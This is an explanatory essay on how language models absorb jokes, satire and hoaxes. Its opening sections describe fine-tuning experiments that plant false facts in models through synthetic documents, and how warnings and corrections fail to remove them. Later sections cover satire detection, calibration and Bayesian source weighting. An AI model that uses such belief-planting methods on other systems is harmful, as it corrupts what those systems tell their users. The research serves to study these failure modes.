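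If this result carries over to real jokes, a label would do more to keep a model from believing The Onion's advice to eat rocks than the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts. The advice contradicts much of what a model has learned about food, whereas general knowledge doesn't rule out a Welsh town having a record number of roundabouts.

Ed Sheeran's gold medal is also absurd, but the warnings barely lowered the average belief rate in the later study. The two teams used different models, and Mayne and colleagues had changed how they produced the documents in ways they thought made models more likely to absorb the claims. The claims are also absurd in different ways. A pop singer is very unlikely to win an Olympic sprint, but an inverse cube law would conflict with most of the physics in the training text.

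Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the apparent source mattered. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing, and it made no clear difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday words reduced belief on some measures, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

Once the model had learned a plausible false claim, the claim was hard to correct. The researchers told the trained model that it had just learned something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. If an assistant repeats a joke it learned in training, asking "Are you sure?" may therefore not help much.

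The researchers did prevent the false belief by training the model on conversations that opened with a description of the false facts, a statement that they were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. This worked less well with ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to role-play without changing its usual answers.

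A simpler explanation is that the opening instruction already contained the false facts, so the model could predict the rest of the conversation from it and had little left to learn. In a short experiment that they left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and did not count that paragraph in the penalty. The model no longer took up the claim at all, which supports this explanation.

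### Learning which sources are reliable

Other evidence suggests that models can learn to absorb more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, give Wikipedia as an example, because its articles are more useful for predicting other text than posts on the forum 4chan are. A model that learned this difference might then learn more from Wikipedia articles that appear later in its training.

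To test the idea, researchers gave famous people meaningless code names and fine-tuned a small model, Pythia, on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags made of random letters. The training text also included questions and answers about the code names. The answers always fitted definitions with the first tag and never fitted definitions with the second. For example, if "xyz is Cleopatra" had the first tag, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

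The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but this time without questions and answers. Nothing in this second stage showed which definitions were right. When they later asked about the new code names, the model's answers still followed the definitions with the reliable tag more often, because it had learned from the first stage which tag to rely on.

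The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size, which suggests it could be stronger in today's much larger models. But the data were artificial, and the researchers have no settled explanation. In one test, the model even did better with a new tag than with the reliable one.

This result is compatible with the failure of the warnings. The model had seen the reliable tag accompany answers that fitted in thousands of cases, whereas it had only the meaning of the warnings about Ed Sheeran to go on. People rarely write web pages that assert something at length while insisting that it is false, so pretraining may give a model little practice in learning from such pages. Mayne and colleagues tried to supply that practice in a small experiment, with mixed or negative results.

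In this experiment, "reliable" also means only that a source agrees with other training text. Agreement is usually a decent guide to truth, but not when the other text is jokes or fringe claims. If hundreds of people retell the gnome joke, the original comedy thread becomes useful for predicting what they wrote, and a model might learn to absorb more from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

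### Why models know that Harry Potter is fiction

Current assistants don't describe Hogwarts as a real school, even though their training text is full of novels, films and satire. Models therefore don't treat every labelled falsehood as true, so the fine-tuning results can't apply unchanged to pretraining.

One explanation is that novels come with many reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles about them. These describe Harry Potter as a character in a series of books, so the denial is in the sentence itself, which is the form that worked. A researcher who worked on *Negation Neglect* recalls a trial outside the paper in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more absurd claims, the final belief rate was near zero.

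Pretraining also mixes a claim with text that conflicts with it. Thousands of pages about the 2024 Olympics name Noah Lyles as the winner of the 100 metres, so a model that always named Ed Sheeran would predict them badly. To predict both these pages and the ones that name Sheeran, a model has to learn when each name is appropriate. Fine-tuning on a single claim does much less to teach this distinction. The ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in probably helped little, because few of them would have been about the subject of the false claim, such as Roman concrete.

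A model may also need a fictional setting to put the claim in. In another informal trial, a researcher trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that supposedly destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, the model often brought up the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. This is only a hint, because the training may have been too weak to teach the model the claim. A bare statement that something is false provides no fictional setting, whereas wizards and Hogwarts would provide an even clearer one than a disaster film.

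The amount of exposure also matters. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false beliefs typically appeared after the model had seen 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single fact in one concentrated run. An April Fools' story with three copies among billions of other pages may have almost no effect.

Later training can repair some faults. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models that almost always answered "false" when judging statements such as "Paris is not in Japan". The internal signal that separates true from false in simple statements tracked only whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning corrected the answers. This kind of repair helps a model use facts it already has, but it can't provide a fact missing from the training text.

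Models may still learn false claims from labelled documents during pretraining. Scientific journals usually mark a retracted paper with a short notice and leave the text unchanged, much like the labelled documents in the experiments. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that some models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but identified it as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They did not pursue this because the training text may also have included copies without the notice. The same could happen with bixonimania, the invented eye disease, now that *Cureus* has retracted the article that cited it.

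The gnome joke would have few of these protections. No other page covers how often to turn a gnome, so nothing conflicts with the advice to give it a quarter turn every season. The advice is plausible, it has no famous fictional setting, and reviewers do not write about comedy threads. The joke's main protection is that it's rare. A joke that thousands of people retell doesn't have that protection, unless some of them also explain that it is a joke.

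### What a satire label can do

The experiments suggest that a satire label is far more useful when an assistant retrieves the page than when a developer trains on it. The belief rate was 15.3% when the documents and their warnings were in the prompt, compared with 88.6% after training on the same documents. A satirical site has good reason to put the label next to its text rather than in a footer, which retrieval software is more likely to drop. But the assistant may still miss a label at the top of an article if it receives only a passage from the middle.

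Denying a claim in the same sentence that states it avoids both problems. The denial stays with the claim when software cuts the page into passages, and models learned this form correctly in training. Ben Black's correction said that his story about Cwmbran was a prank. He could also have replaced the claim with "Guinness World Records has not recognised Cwmbran for its roundabouts", and fact-checkers could word their articles in the same way. Giving the true version should also help, though in the experiment the belief rate was still 39.9% when the full false story remained beside it.

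Comedians can't reasonably write like this, because it would ruin the joke, so the task falls to people who write about the joke afterwards and to developers. Developers could put each page's web address before its text, as Gao and colleagues did, to give a model a chance to learn which sites publish satire. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work gives some reason to expect this to help, but Gao and colleagues measured general performance, not whether their model repeated fewer jokes.

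Developers could also remove all satire from the training text. That would stop a model from learning the jokes as facts, but if someone asked about the gnome thread, the model could not explain the joke without a search.

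## Telling sincere claims from irony, satire and hoaxes

Developers have to recognise satire before they can label it or remove it from training text. An assistant that retrieves the gnome thread also has to judge its sincerity, meaning whether the author wants readers to believe it. Sincerity is separate from truth. The society that warns about gnome damp is sincere but wrong, and the comedian who recommends a quarter turn every season may happen to be right, because turning a painted figure evens out the fading.

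### What the author wants readers to believe

The common words for insincere writing differ mainly in what the author wants from readers.

| Kind of text | Does the author believe it? | What the author wants from readers | Gnome example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere claim | Yes | To believe it | The society's leaflet about damp |
| Lie | No | To believe it and never find out | A shop says that gnomes crack without its £40 turntable |
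| Hoax | No | To believe it, often only until the author reveals the trick | An invented institute publishes a study of gnome rotation |
| Irony | No | To notice that the author doesn't mean it | "I turn mine hourly", written to someone who fusses over a lawn |
| Satire | No | To see through it and think less of a real target | A ministry issues a 90-page gnome-turning code |
| Parody | Usually not | To recognise the style it imitates | A gnome care guide in the style of a luxury watch manual |

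These categories overlap. The Onion's articles are satire, but they are also full of irony and parody newspaper writing. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) defines satire fairly narrowly, as articles that deliberately expose real people, organisations or events to ridicule. The gnome thread might not make fun of anyone, so a program that looks for this kind of satire could miss it.

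Sincerity can also change from one sentence to the next. A satirical article about a mayor usually gets the mayor's name and town right. Smădu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that clues to satire are spread unevenly through articles, so if an assistant receives only one passage, that passage may contain no clues.

### Irony as echo and as pretence

In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed one of the two main accounts of how irony works. In their account, an ironic speaker echoes a thought that somebody else has had, or might have, while showing that they reject it. If a friend promised sunshine for a picnic and it rains, saying "Lovely weather" echoes the promise. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) takes its definition of sarcasm from Wilson's later work. Under that definition, the literal and intended meanings differ, and the author uses the difference to reject an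 earlier statement, often with contempt.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that someone speaking ironically is pretending. A person who says "Lovely weather" in the rain pretends to be a fool who means it, talking to a listener who would believe it, and expects the real audience to recognize the pretense.

Each account fits poorly with an example that fits the other well. The philosopher Paul Grice imagined a man who sees a car with a smashed window and remarks that all its windows are intact. He is obviously pretending, but the remark is baffling rather than ironic. On Sperber and Wilson's account, this is because nobody had suggested that the windows were intact, so there was nothing to echo. If the owner had just boasted about how safe the street was, the same remark would be ironic.

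The pretence account fits Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) better than the echo account does. The essay recommends that poor Irish parents sell their babies as food. Nobody had suggested this, so it is hard to say whose thought Swift was echoing, and easier to see him as playing a heartless economist. A defender of the echo account could answer that he was echoing a cold way of talking about the poor. That is plausible, but an account that allows such loose echoes could fit almost anything.

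The two accounts suggest different clues. If irony is an echo, readers should look for the remark that the author is mocking, perhaps in the post that started the comedy thread. If it is pretence, it helps to know how the author writes when not pretending. Both clues usually lie outside the passage that an assistant receives. An assistant that takes irony literally is like the listener in Clark and Gerrig's account who believes the fool the speaker is pretending to be.

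### Poe's law and the page that denied being satire

In August 2005, during a debate about creationism on a Christian internet forum, one user told another that it was good they had added a winking face because "otherwise people might think you are serious." Nathan Poe replied that without a winking face or some other blatant sign of humour, someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views of all kinds. Jerry Schwarz had given similar advice in 1983, when he warned users of Usenet, an early discussion network, that readers would take unmarked satire seriously however obvious it seemed to the author.

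Poe's law is the modest claim that some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for a sincere statement of it. It matters most for fringe claims, because a parody of the gnome damp society would read much like the society's own leaflet. The confusion also helps some sincere people, who post extreme views without any sign of humour and then say they were joking when others object.

Thomas Germain added the words "this is not satire" to his hot-dog page, but on both accounts of irony the page could still be a joke. If he was playing a boastful journalist, the denial can be part of the act, since such a journalist would say the same thing. It can also echo the nervous disclaimers on dubious websites.

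An author's admission that a story is satire is better evidence than a denial, because a hoaxer who wants people to believe the story has no reason to label it satire. The main exception is an author who is already under attack for the story and calls it satire to escape blame.

### Explaining a joke and spotting one

When told that an article is satire, a current leading model can usually explain the joke. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical news site. They asked models which real event, person or habit each article made fun of. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 4.1 and 4.5, though they were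 tested on only 100 articles, all from the Betoota Advocate.

Roughly half of the small models' answers got the lowest score. They frequently repeated the article's invented people and events as fact, much as Google's AI Overview did with the advice to eat rocks. The models could search the web, and the task made clear that the article was satire, so a label alone would not have prevented these errors. The scores look broadly trustworthy. When the researchers rated 50 of one small model's answers themselves, their scores correlated with Gemini's, although Gemini's were lower.

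Gupta and colleagues also tested an idea close to Clark and Gerrig's, that of the unreliable narrator, whose view readers can tell the author doesn't share. They asked models to describe the narrator's view, the author's view and how the difference between them created the joke. This improved the small models' explanations in nearly every comparison. But a prompt with the same steps and no mention of a narrator did better than the narrator prompt in seven comparisons out of eight. The improvement probably came from splitting up the task, so it is little evidence for the pretence account.

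Spotting satire in a single sentence is much harder. Smădu and colleagues took sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news and used software to replace some of the words with English, German, French or Italian ones, mixing languages as multilingual speakers sometimes do. They scored models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of sentences labelled satire that are satire) and recall R (the share of the satire that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences. If both kinds are equally common, guessing by coin toss scores about 50%.

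| Model | Original Romanian sentences | Mixed-language sentences checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | not tested | 55.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | 59.1% |

These are poor scores for strong models, but the test was unusually hard. Each sentence stood alone, with placeholders instead of names, so a model could not use background knowledge about a politician or a town. The 391 checked sentences were also variants of only 50 originals. The results are a reason to be cautious about search tools that pass on short fragments, but they don't show that GPT-6 would mistake a whole article from The Onion for real news.

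The models mistook satire for fact, and also fact for satire. GPT-5 mini labeled between 26% and 30% of the factual mixed-language sentences as satire. An older model, Gemma 3 27B, mislabeled 76% of the factual sentences in the original Romanian, and 98% after the software had swapped words at random. An assistant that often mistakes fact for satire would catch the gnome joke, but it would also dismiss the museum conservator.

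Deadpan humour is difficult for people too. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorted lines of dialogue into seven kinds of sarcasm or none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested but now an old one, got 57% right overall but recognised only 33% of the deadpan lines. Human agreement was 55% on those lines and 95% on lines that weren't sarcastic. The models had only the text, without the speaker's voice or face, as an assistant does when it reads a forum.

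### Detectors that learn the wrong clue

A program can score well on a test like these without learning anything about irony or deception. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on one collection of texts and tested it on another. One English collection took all its real news from the news agency Reuters and all its fake news from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The model sorted new articles from this collection perfectly, and so did much simpler programs that relied on word frequencies. On a second collection, the model's accuracy was 50%. Haroon attributes this to the model having learned to recognise Reuters.

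A model trained to detect fake Urdu news may have relied on article length, which was a false clue. In the collection it was trained on, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model was 93% accurate on new articles from that collection, but it called 99.7% of the articles in another collection fake, when half of them were real and nearly all were long. Haroon checked this explanation by cutting every article in the first collection to 50 words, which barely lowered the accuracy. The check was too weak to rule out length, because most real articles were already under 50 words and so were still shorter than the fake ones.

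Performance dropped less for sarcasm detection. A model trained on debate forum posts was 79% accurate on other forum posts and 64% accurate on tweets, so some of what it had learned carried over to tweets.

Satire detectors have the same problem. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which detectors relied on clues to the publisher. This can work, since nearly everything in The Onion is a joke, and a detector that recognized its house style might have caught the copy on the geology company's website. But clues to the publisher would not have helped with Ben Black's April Fools' story, which he wrote in the same style as his real news. Testing a detector on the same few satirical publications it was trained on can't reveal this weakness.

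### Sarcastic passages among search results

Reichman and colleagues measured how much sarcasm in retrieved text harms an assistant's answers. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each factual question and had language models rewrite passages sarcastically. In one version, all ten passages were sarcastic but accurate. In two others, some of the sarcastic passages contained false statements, including wrong answers to the question.

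Sarcasm alone did little harm to the four models' accuracy, which changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points when every passage was sarcastic but accurate. When the researchers put false sarcastic passages next to correct ones, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.9 points. However, no version presented the same false facts in a neutral tone, so the falsehoods may have caused most of the drop.

The researchers tried three remedies: prompting the model to consider each passage's tone and intention, tagging each passage as sarcastic or not with a detector they had trained on Reddit comments, and having another model rewrite every passage in a neutral tone. They report that the prompt raised accuracy by 1.8% in relative terms and that neutral rewriting added 1.3%. Since the models started at about 45%, each gain was less than one percentage point. The quality of the tags hardly mattered. Average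 accuracy with the detector's tags was within 0.1 points of average accuracy with fully correct tags.

Those averages hide big differences between models. This table gives each model's average accuracy over the original test and its three sarcastic versions:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 8B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 43.5% | 47.8% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| Prompt and detector's tags | 47.9% | 45.2% | 44.1% | 45.8% |
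| Prompt, tags and neutral rewriting | 47.4% | 49.6% | 43.2% | 45.2% |

The prompt and tags helped the smaller Llama model a lot and made the larger one worse, although the paper's text describes the larger one's result as an improvement. With rewriting added, both Llama models did better than with no remedy, while both Mistral models did slightly worse. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so there is little reason to expect these remedies to help a current assistant much.

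A follow-up paper, *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), tested neutral rewriting on Llama 2 and Qwen 2 models that already had the prompt and tags. The rewriting raised average accuracy by 2.8 points when the sarcastic passages were accurate, but changed it by less than half a point when some contained false facts. A neutral tone makes a passage easier to read but doesn't help a model identify false claims in it.

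Neutral rewriting could even do harm when the source is a joke. A neutral version of the comedy thread would keep the claim that garden gnomes need a quarter turn every season but remove the last signs of humour. The models in this experiment apparently didn't treat sarcasm as a warning, so they lost nothing when it was removed, but a better model might lose a useful cue.

### Who decides whether a text was sarcastic

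All these scores depend on someone's judgment of which texts were sarcastic. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) uses labels from the people who wrote the comments. Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and the researchers found about 1.3 million such comments among 533 million. They checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand. About 1% of the marked comments were not sarcastic, and 2% of the unmarked ones clearly were.

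Only 0.25% of all the comments carried the mark, so an error rate of 2% means there were about eight unmarked sarcastic comments for every marked one. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten comments, but it suggests that a missing "/s" is weak evidence of sincerity. A program trained on this collection learns about sarcasm mostly from comments whose writers thought readers might miss it.

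*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, reuses Khodak and colleagues' data and notes that readers often need the picture or article that came with a post to understand a comment. It kept only comments of at least 100 characters that had a reply, which left 679 of 64,666 examples.

Other researchers have readers supply the labels, which gives different answers. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones of their own, and to explain the sarcasm. They collected 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. Three other people then judged each tweet in part of the collection, and their majority labels had an F1 of only 0.616 against what the writers had meant. In an older collection, readers who couldn't see the hashtags judged 58% of the tweets tagged as sarcastic to be sincere. Readers' backgrounds also matter,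 since Indian and American readers disagreed with each other more than Americans did among themselves.

Authors' labels are the right standard for sincerity because only authors know what they meant, though they can misreport it, for example by falsely claiming afterwards that they were joking. Readers' labels measure how a text comes across. An assistant could use these too, because a joke that most people would take seriously needs a clearer warning than one that nobody would. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduced a dataset in which authors rated the sarcasm in their own replies from 1 to 6 and other people rated the same replies.

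### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a page is satire doesn't show how unsure the assistant is. If the assistant gives probabilities instead, researchers can check its calibration. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the pages it rates 80% likely to be satire will be satire.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines it as

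B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of judgements, pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. For satire, pᵢ can be the probability that page i is satire, with yᵢ equal to 1 if it is. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an assistant rates each of 100 pages 80% likely to be satire, and 60 of them are. Each satirical page adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other 40 adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score is (60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64)/100 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by rating every page 50%. If it had rated every page 60%, the score would have been (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36)/100 = 0.24.

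Under this rule, the assistant does best by reporting its honest estimate. If a share q of the pages is satire and the assistant gives every page the same probability p of being satire, the score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part doesn't depend on p, so the score is lowest when p = q. In the example, the first part is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for the overconfident rating, which is exactly the difference between the two scores.

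However, an assistant that rates all 100 pages at 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which pages are jokes. If it instead rates 50 pages at 90%, of which 45 are satire, and the other 50 at 30%, of which 15 are satire, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score falls to 0.15 because the ratings help separate the jokes from the rest.

Researchers also use the expected calibration error. They group judgements by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The error would be 0.20 for the assistant that said 80% and zero for both of the calibrated ones. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reflect how well an assistant tells pages apart.

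### Trap questions in surveys

Pollsters can estimate how many people answer insincerely, without identifying them, by adding a question to which almost nobody can truthfully answer yes. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in an online opt-in survey, which anyone can join, said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to 0%.

Insincere answers can distort poll results on serious questions. A widely reported opt-in poll in December 2023 suggested that about a fifth of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, only 3% of adults under 30 said so. An assistant that retrieved news stories about the first poll would find journalists repeating insincere answers in good faith.

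A trap question allows a rough correction. Suppose that in an opt-in survey, 15% of people say they turn their garden gnomes and 12% say they command a submarine. If everyone in the second group says yes to everything, only 3 of the other 88 people in every 100 turn their gnomes, or about 3.4%. But that assumption could easily be wrong. Trap questions miss jokers who spot them. They also catch people who answer carelessly or tick boxes quickly to collect a reward, so they can't separate jokes from other unreliable answers.

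An author's other posts can help identify jokes on web pages, which have no trap questions to serve that purpose. If the person who recommends turning gnomes also claims to have trained a hedgehog as an accountant, the gnome advice is probably a joke. Some sarcasm detectors already use an author's earlier tweets this way, according to Oprea and Magdy. The method works badly for someone like Ben Black, who joked on only one day of the year.

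### Has anyone measured calibration for sincerity?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well current AI assistants' stated probabilities match what authors meant. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) examines how sarcasm affects the confidence of programs that judge whether a post is positive or negative, not whether its author was joking. It notes that researchers had not systematically studied the calibration of such programs on ambiguous social media posts.

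The closest measurement is of small classifiers. In *WISE*, Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026) trained ten of them to separate satire from fake news, using the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts. Their accuracy ranged from 82% to 88%, their Brier scores from 0.094 to 0.131 and their expected calibration errors from 0.037 to 0.064. These are good results, but because all the titles came from Reddit, the classifiers may have learned to recognize the habits of particular forums.

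Half of the titles were satire, so the probabilities are also hard to use where the share of satire is different. The most accurate classifier correctly labelled 87% of the satire, but it also labelled 12% of the fake news as satire. If it made errors at the same rates on 10,000 ordinary web pages, 100 of them satirical, it would label 87 of those and almost 1,200 others as satire. Only about 7% of the pages it labelled as satire would be satire, so its probabilities would be far too high. On the gnome question, where most of the pages are jokes, they would be too low.

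Other research uses models to predict how much readers will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition that scored predictions of how people's ratings of irony and sarcasm would be distributed. In one entry, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a reasoning model predicted how many people would choose each point on a six-point sarcasm scale. A model could predict these ratings perfectly without identifying what the author meant. If five out of six readers take a deadpan joke seriously, an accurate forecast will show mostly low sarcasm ratings, even though the author was joking.

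Results from other subjects suggest that assistants would be overconfident when judging whether a claim is sincere. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, with the most overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest ones. Deadpan humour is hard to recognise, so a model may be too sure of its judgment there and too hesitant about an obvious Onion headline.

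The newest models may be better at this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) covers a comparable problem, deciding whether a face is a photograph or a fake. In tests in June 2026, Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Portraits and jokes are different enough that these results are only a reason to test the newest models on jokes.

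Such a test would not be difficult to build. Researchers could collect jokes, hoaxes and sincere fringe posts from authors who had said privately what they meant, then ask assistants how likely each post was to be sincere. They should show each post with and without its thread and website, because assistants often lack that context. They should also score refusals. *ConfidenceBench* treats a refusal as a random guess, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that decline the hardest questions. In a sincerity test, that would mean counting each refusal as a rating of 50%.

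## How much repetition, silence and source reputation should count

Even an assistant that recognises every joke has to decide how much one page should change its estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, how much thirty agreeing pages add, and what to conclude when a search finds nothing.

### What one page is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule is

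odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change how likely the claim is.

Suppose an assistant finds a page claiming that garden gnomes crack unless someone turns them every season. Before finding the page, the assistant gave the claim a 1% chance of being true, because few household rules of this kind are. In this invented example, the probability that such a page would exist is 0.5 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.22, made up of 0.02 for an honest mistake and 0.2 for a joke. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.22, or about 2.3, which raises the odds from 1/99 to 2.3/99, a probability of about 2.2%.

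The page is weak evidence mainly because it might be a joke. If the assistant could rule that out, the ratio would be 0.5/0.02 = 25 and the probability would rise to 20%. A partial clue to sincerity helps less. If 90% of sincere pages but only 30% of jokes appear on a site with a contact address, a page on such a site has a ratio of (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 5.8. A page that isn't a joke could still be a lie. If there is a 0.05 chance that a company selling gnome turntables made the claim up, the ratio without jokes falls from 25 to 0.5/0.07, or 7.1.

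| What the assistant assumes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that gnomes crack |
|---|---|---|
| One page, which may be a joke | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| One page with a partial clue that it is sincere | 5.8 | 5.5% |
| One page, certainly not a joke but perhaps a lie | 7.1 | 6.7% |
| One page, certainly neither a joke nor a lie | 25 | 20% |
| Ten pages that may be jokes, counted as independent | about 3,700 | 97% |

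Nobody knows the real figures for gnomes, but the method needs only their ratio, so halving them all in the example would leave the answer the same. The starting probability matters a great deal. An assistant that began at 10% instead of 1% would reach 20% after reading one possible joke, the same figure the other assistant reaches only after ruling jokes out. The sensible way to choose a starting probability is to ask how often similar claims have proved true, though two careful people could disagree about which claims are similar.

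### Ten copies of one page

The 97% in the last row comes from applying the ratio of 2.3 ten times, which is correct only if ten people each found out about gnomes separately. If nine of them copied the first, the assistant should ask how probable each copy was once the original existed. A site that copies everything would have copied the page whether or not gnomes crack, so its copy has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 2.2%.

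A copy is evidence for a claim if the person who made it checked the claim first. Suppose an editor would republish 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones. The editor's copy is three times as likely to appear if the story is true, so it raises the probability that the story is true from 2.2% to 6.4%, a larger increase than nine hundred careless copies could produce.

Many real cases lie between a pure copy and an independent report. Two gnome owners might have read the same bad book and then each looked at their own gnomes. For numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, *k* reports with correlation ρ are worth

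k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of further reports could bring the total above 2. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the corresponding values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent reports when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 1.27 when it is 0.6. Three exact copies are worth one.

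Websites can seem to agree on a claim when they have only copied it from one another. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search-marketing consultant lilyraynyc describes asking Perplexity in 2025 for recent news about search. Perplexity described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system, citing two marketing agencies' blogs, but there had been no such update. The consultant thinks an AI system made it up and other sites' automated writing tools then copied it from one another. This is a guess, but it would explain why several sites described the same nonexistent update.

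An assistant usually can't see who copied whom, but it can look for shared mistakes. There are many ways to be wrong, so two authors who make the same odd error probably have a common source. Ben Black invented a resident for his roundabout story, so any site that quoted that resident must have taken the quote from him, directly or through someone else. Shared correct details are weaker evidence of copying, because two people who each measured the same gnome would also agree.

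Another objection is that discounting can go too far. Three neighbours who each saw a gnome crack are three witnesses, even if they all post on the same forum. An assistant that counted them as one for that reason would discard most of their evidence.

### When only believers and jokers write

Even pages that nobody copied can be weak evidence if the people who would have disagreed never wrote anything. The society that links north-facing gnomes to damp will publish leaflets about it whether or not the theory is true, while builders who have never noticed a connection don't write articles saying so. Suppose an assistant has a 0.90 probability of finding such a leaflet if gnomes do cause damp and 0.85 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so finding a leaflet raises the probability of the claim from 1% to only 1.06%.

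Unanimity therefore means little here. If all forty pages support the theory, the assistant has learned who writes about gnomes and damp, but very little about damp itself. The same applies to jokes, because people who find the quarter-turn rule funny retell it and the rest leave without writing about it.

Enthusiasts write nearly everything about minor subjects, but this argument doesn't dismiss all of it. How much their reports should count depends on whether they would have published the opposite result if they had found it. The gnome society would not have. But suppose a moss society surveys a wood every year and posts the list whatever it finds. If it would report a rare species with probability 0.8 when the species is there and 0.1 when it isn't, its report has a ratio of 8.

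Believers can also produce evidence that others can check without trusting them. Nearly everyone who writes about black holes believes in them, but that is no reason for doubt, because observations that others could repeat convinced astronomers. If the gnome society measured the damp in sixty houses, turned half the gnomes and measured again, the results would deserve attention. An assistant would still need to know whether the society had run the test five times and published only the one that worked.

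### When silence is evidence

If gnomes caused damp, surely some surveyor would have mentioned it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg named a 2011 chapter after this kind of reasoning, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Such reasoning can be very strong or worthless. Under Bayes' rule, its strength depends on the likelihood ratio for silence, which is the probability of hearing nothing if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing nothing if it is false.

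Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the conditions from Goldberg's 2010 book *Relying on Others* with an example. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She has seen nothing about it in the news, so she concludes that it isn't true. On Goldberg's account, five conditions make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, as long as she isn't right merely by luck:

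1. Some person or organisation tends to report on matters of this kind.
2. It reliably discovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
4. She has come across no such report.
5. She would have come across one if it existed.

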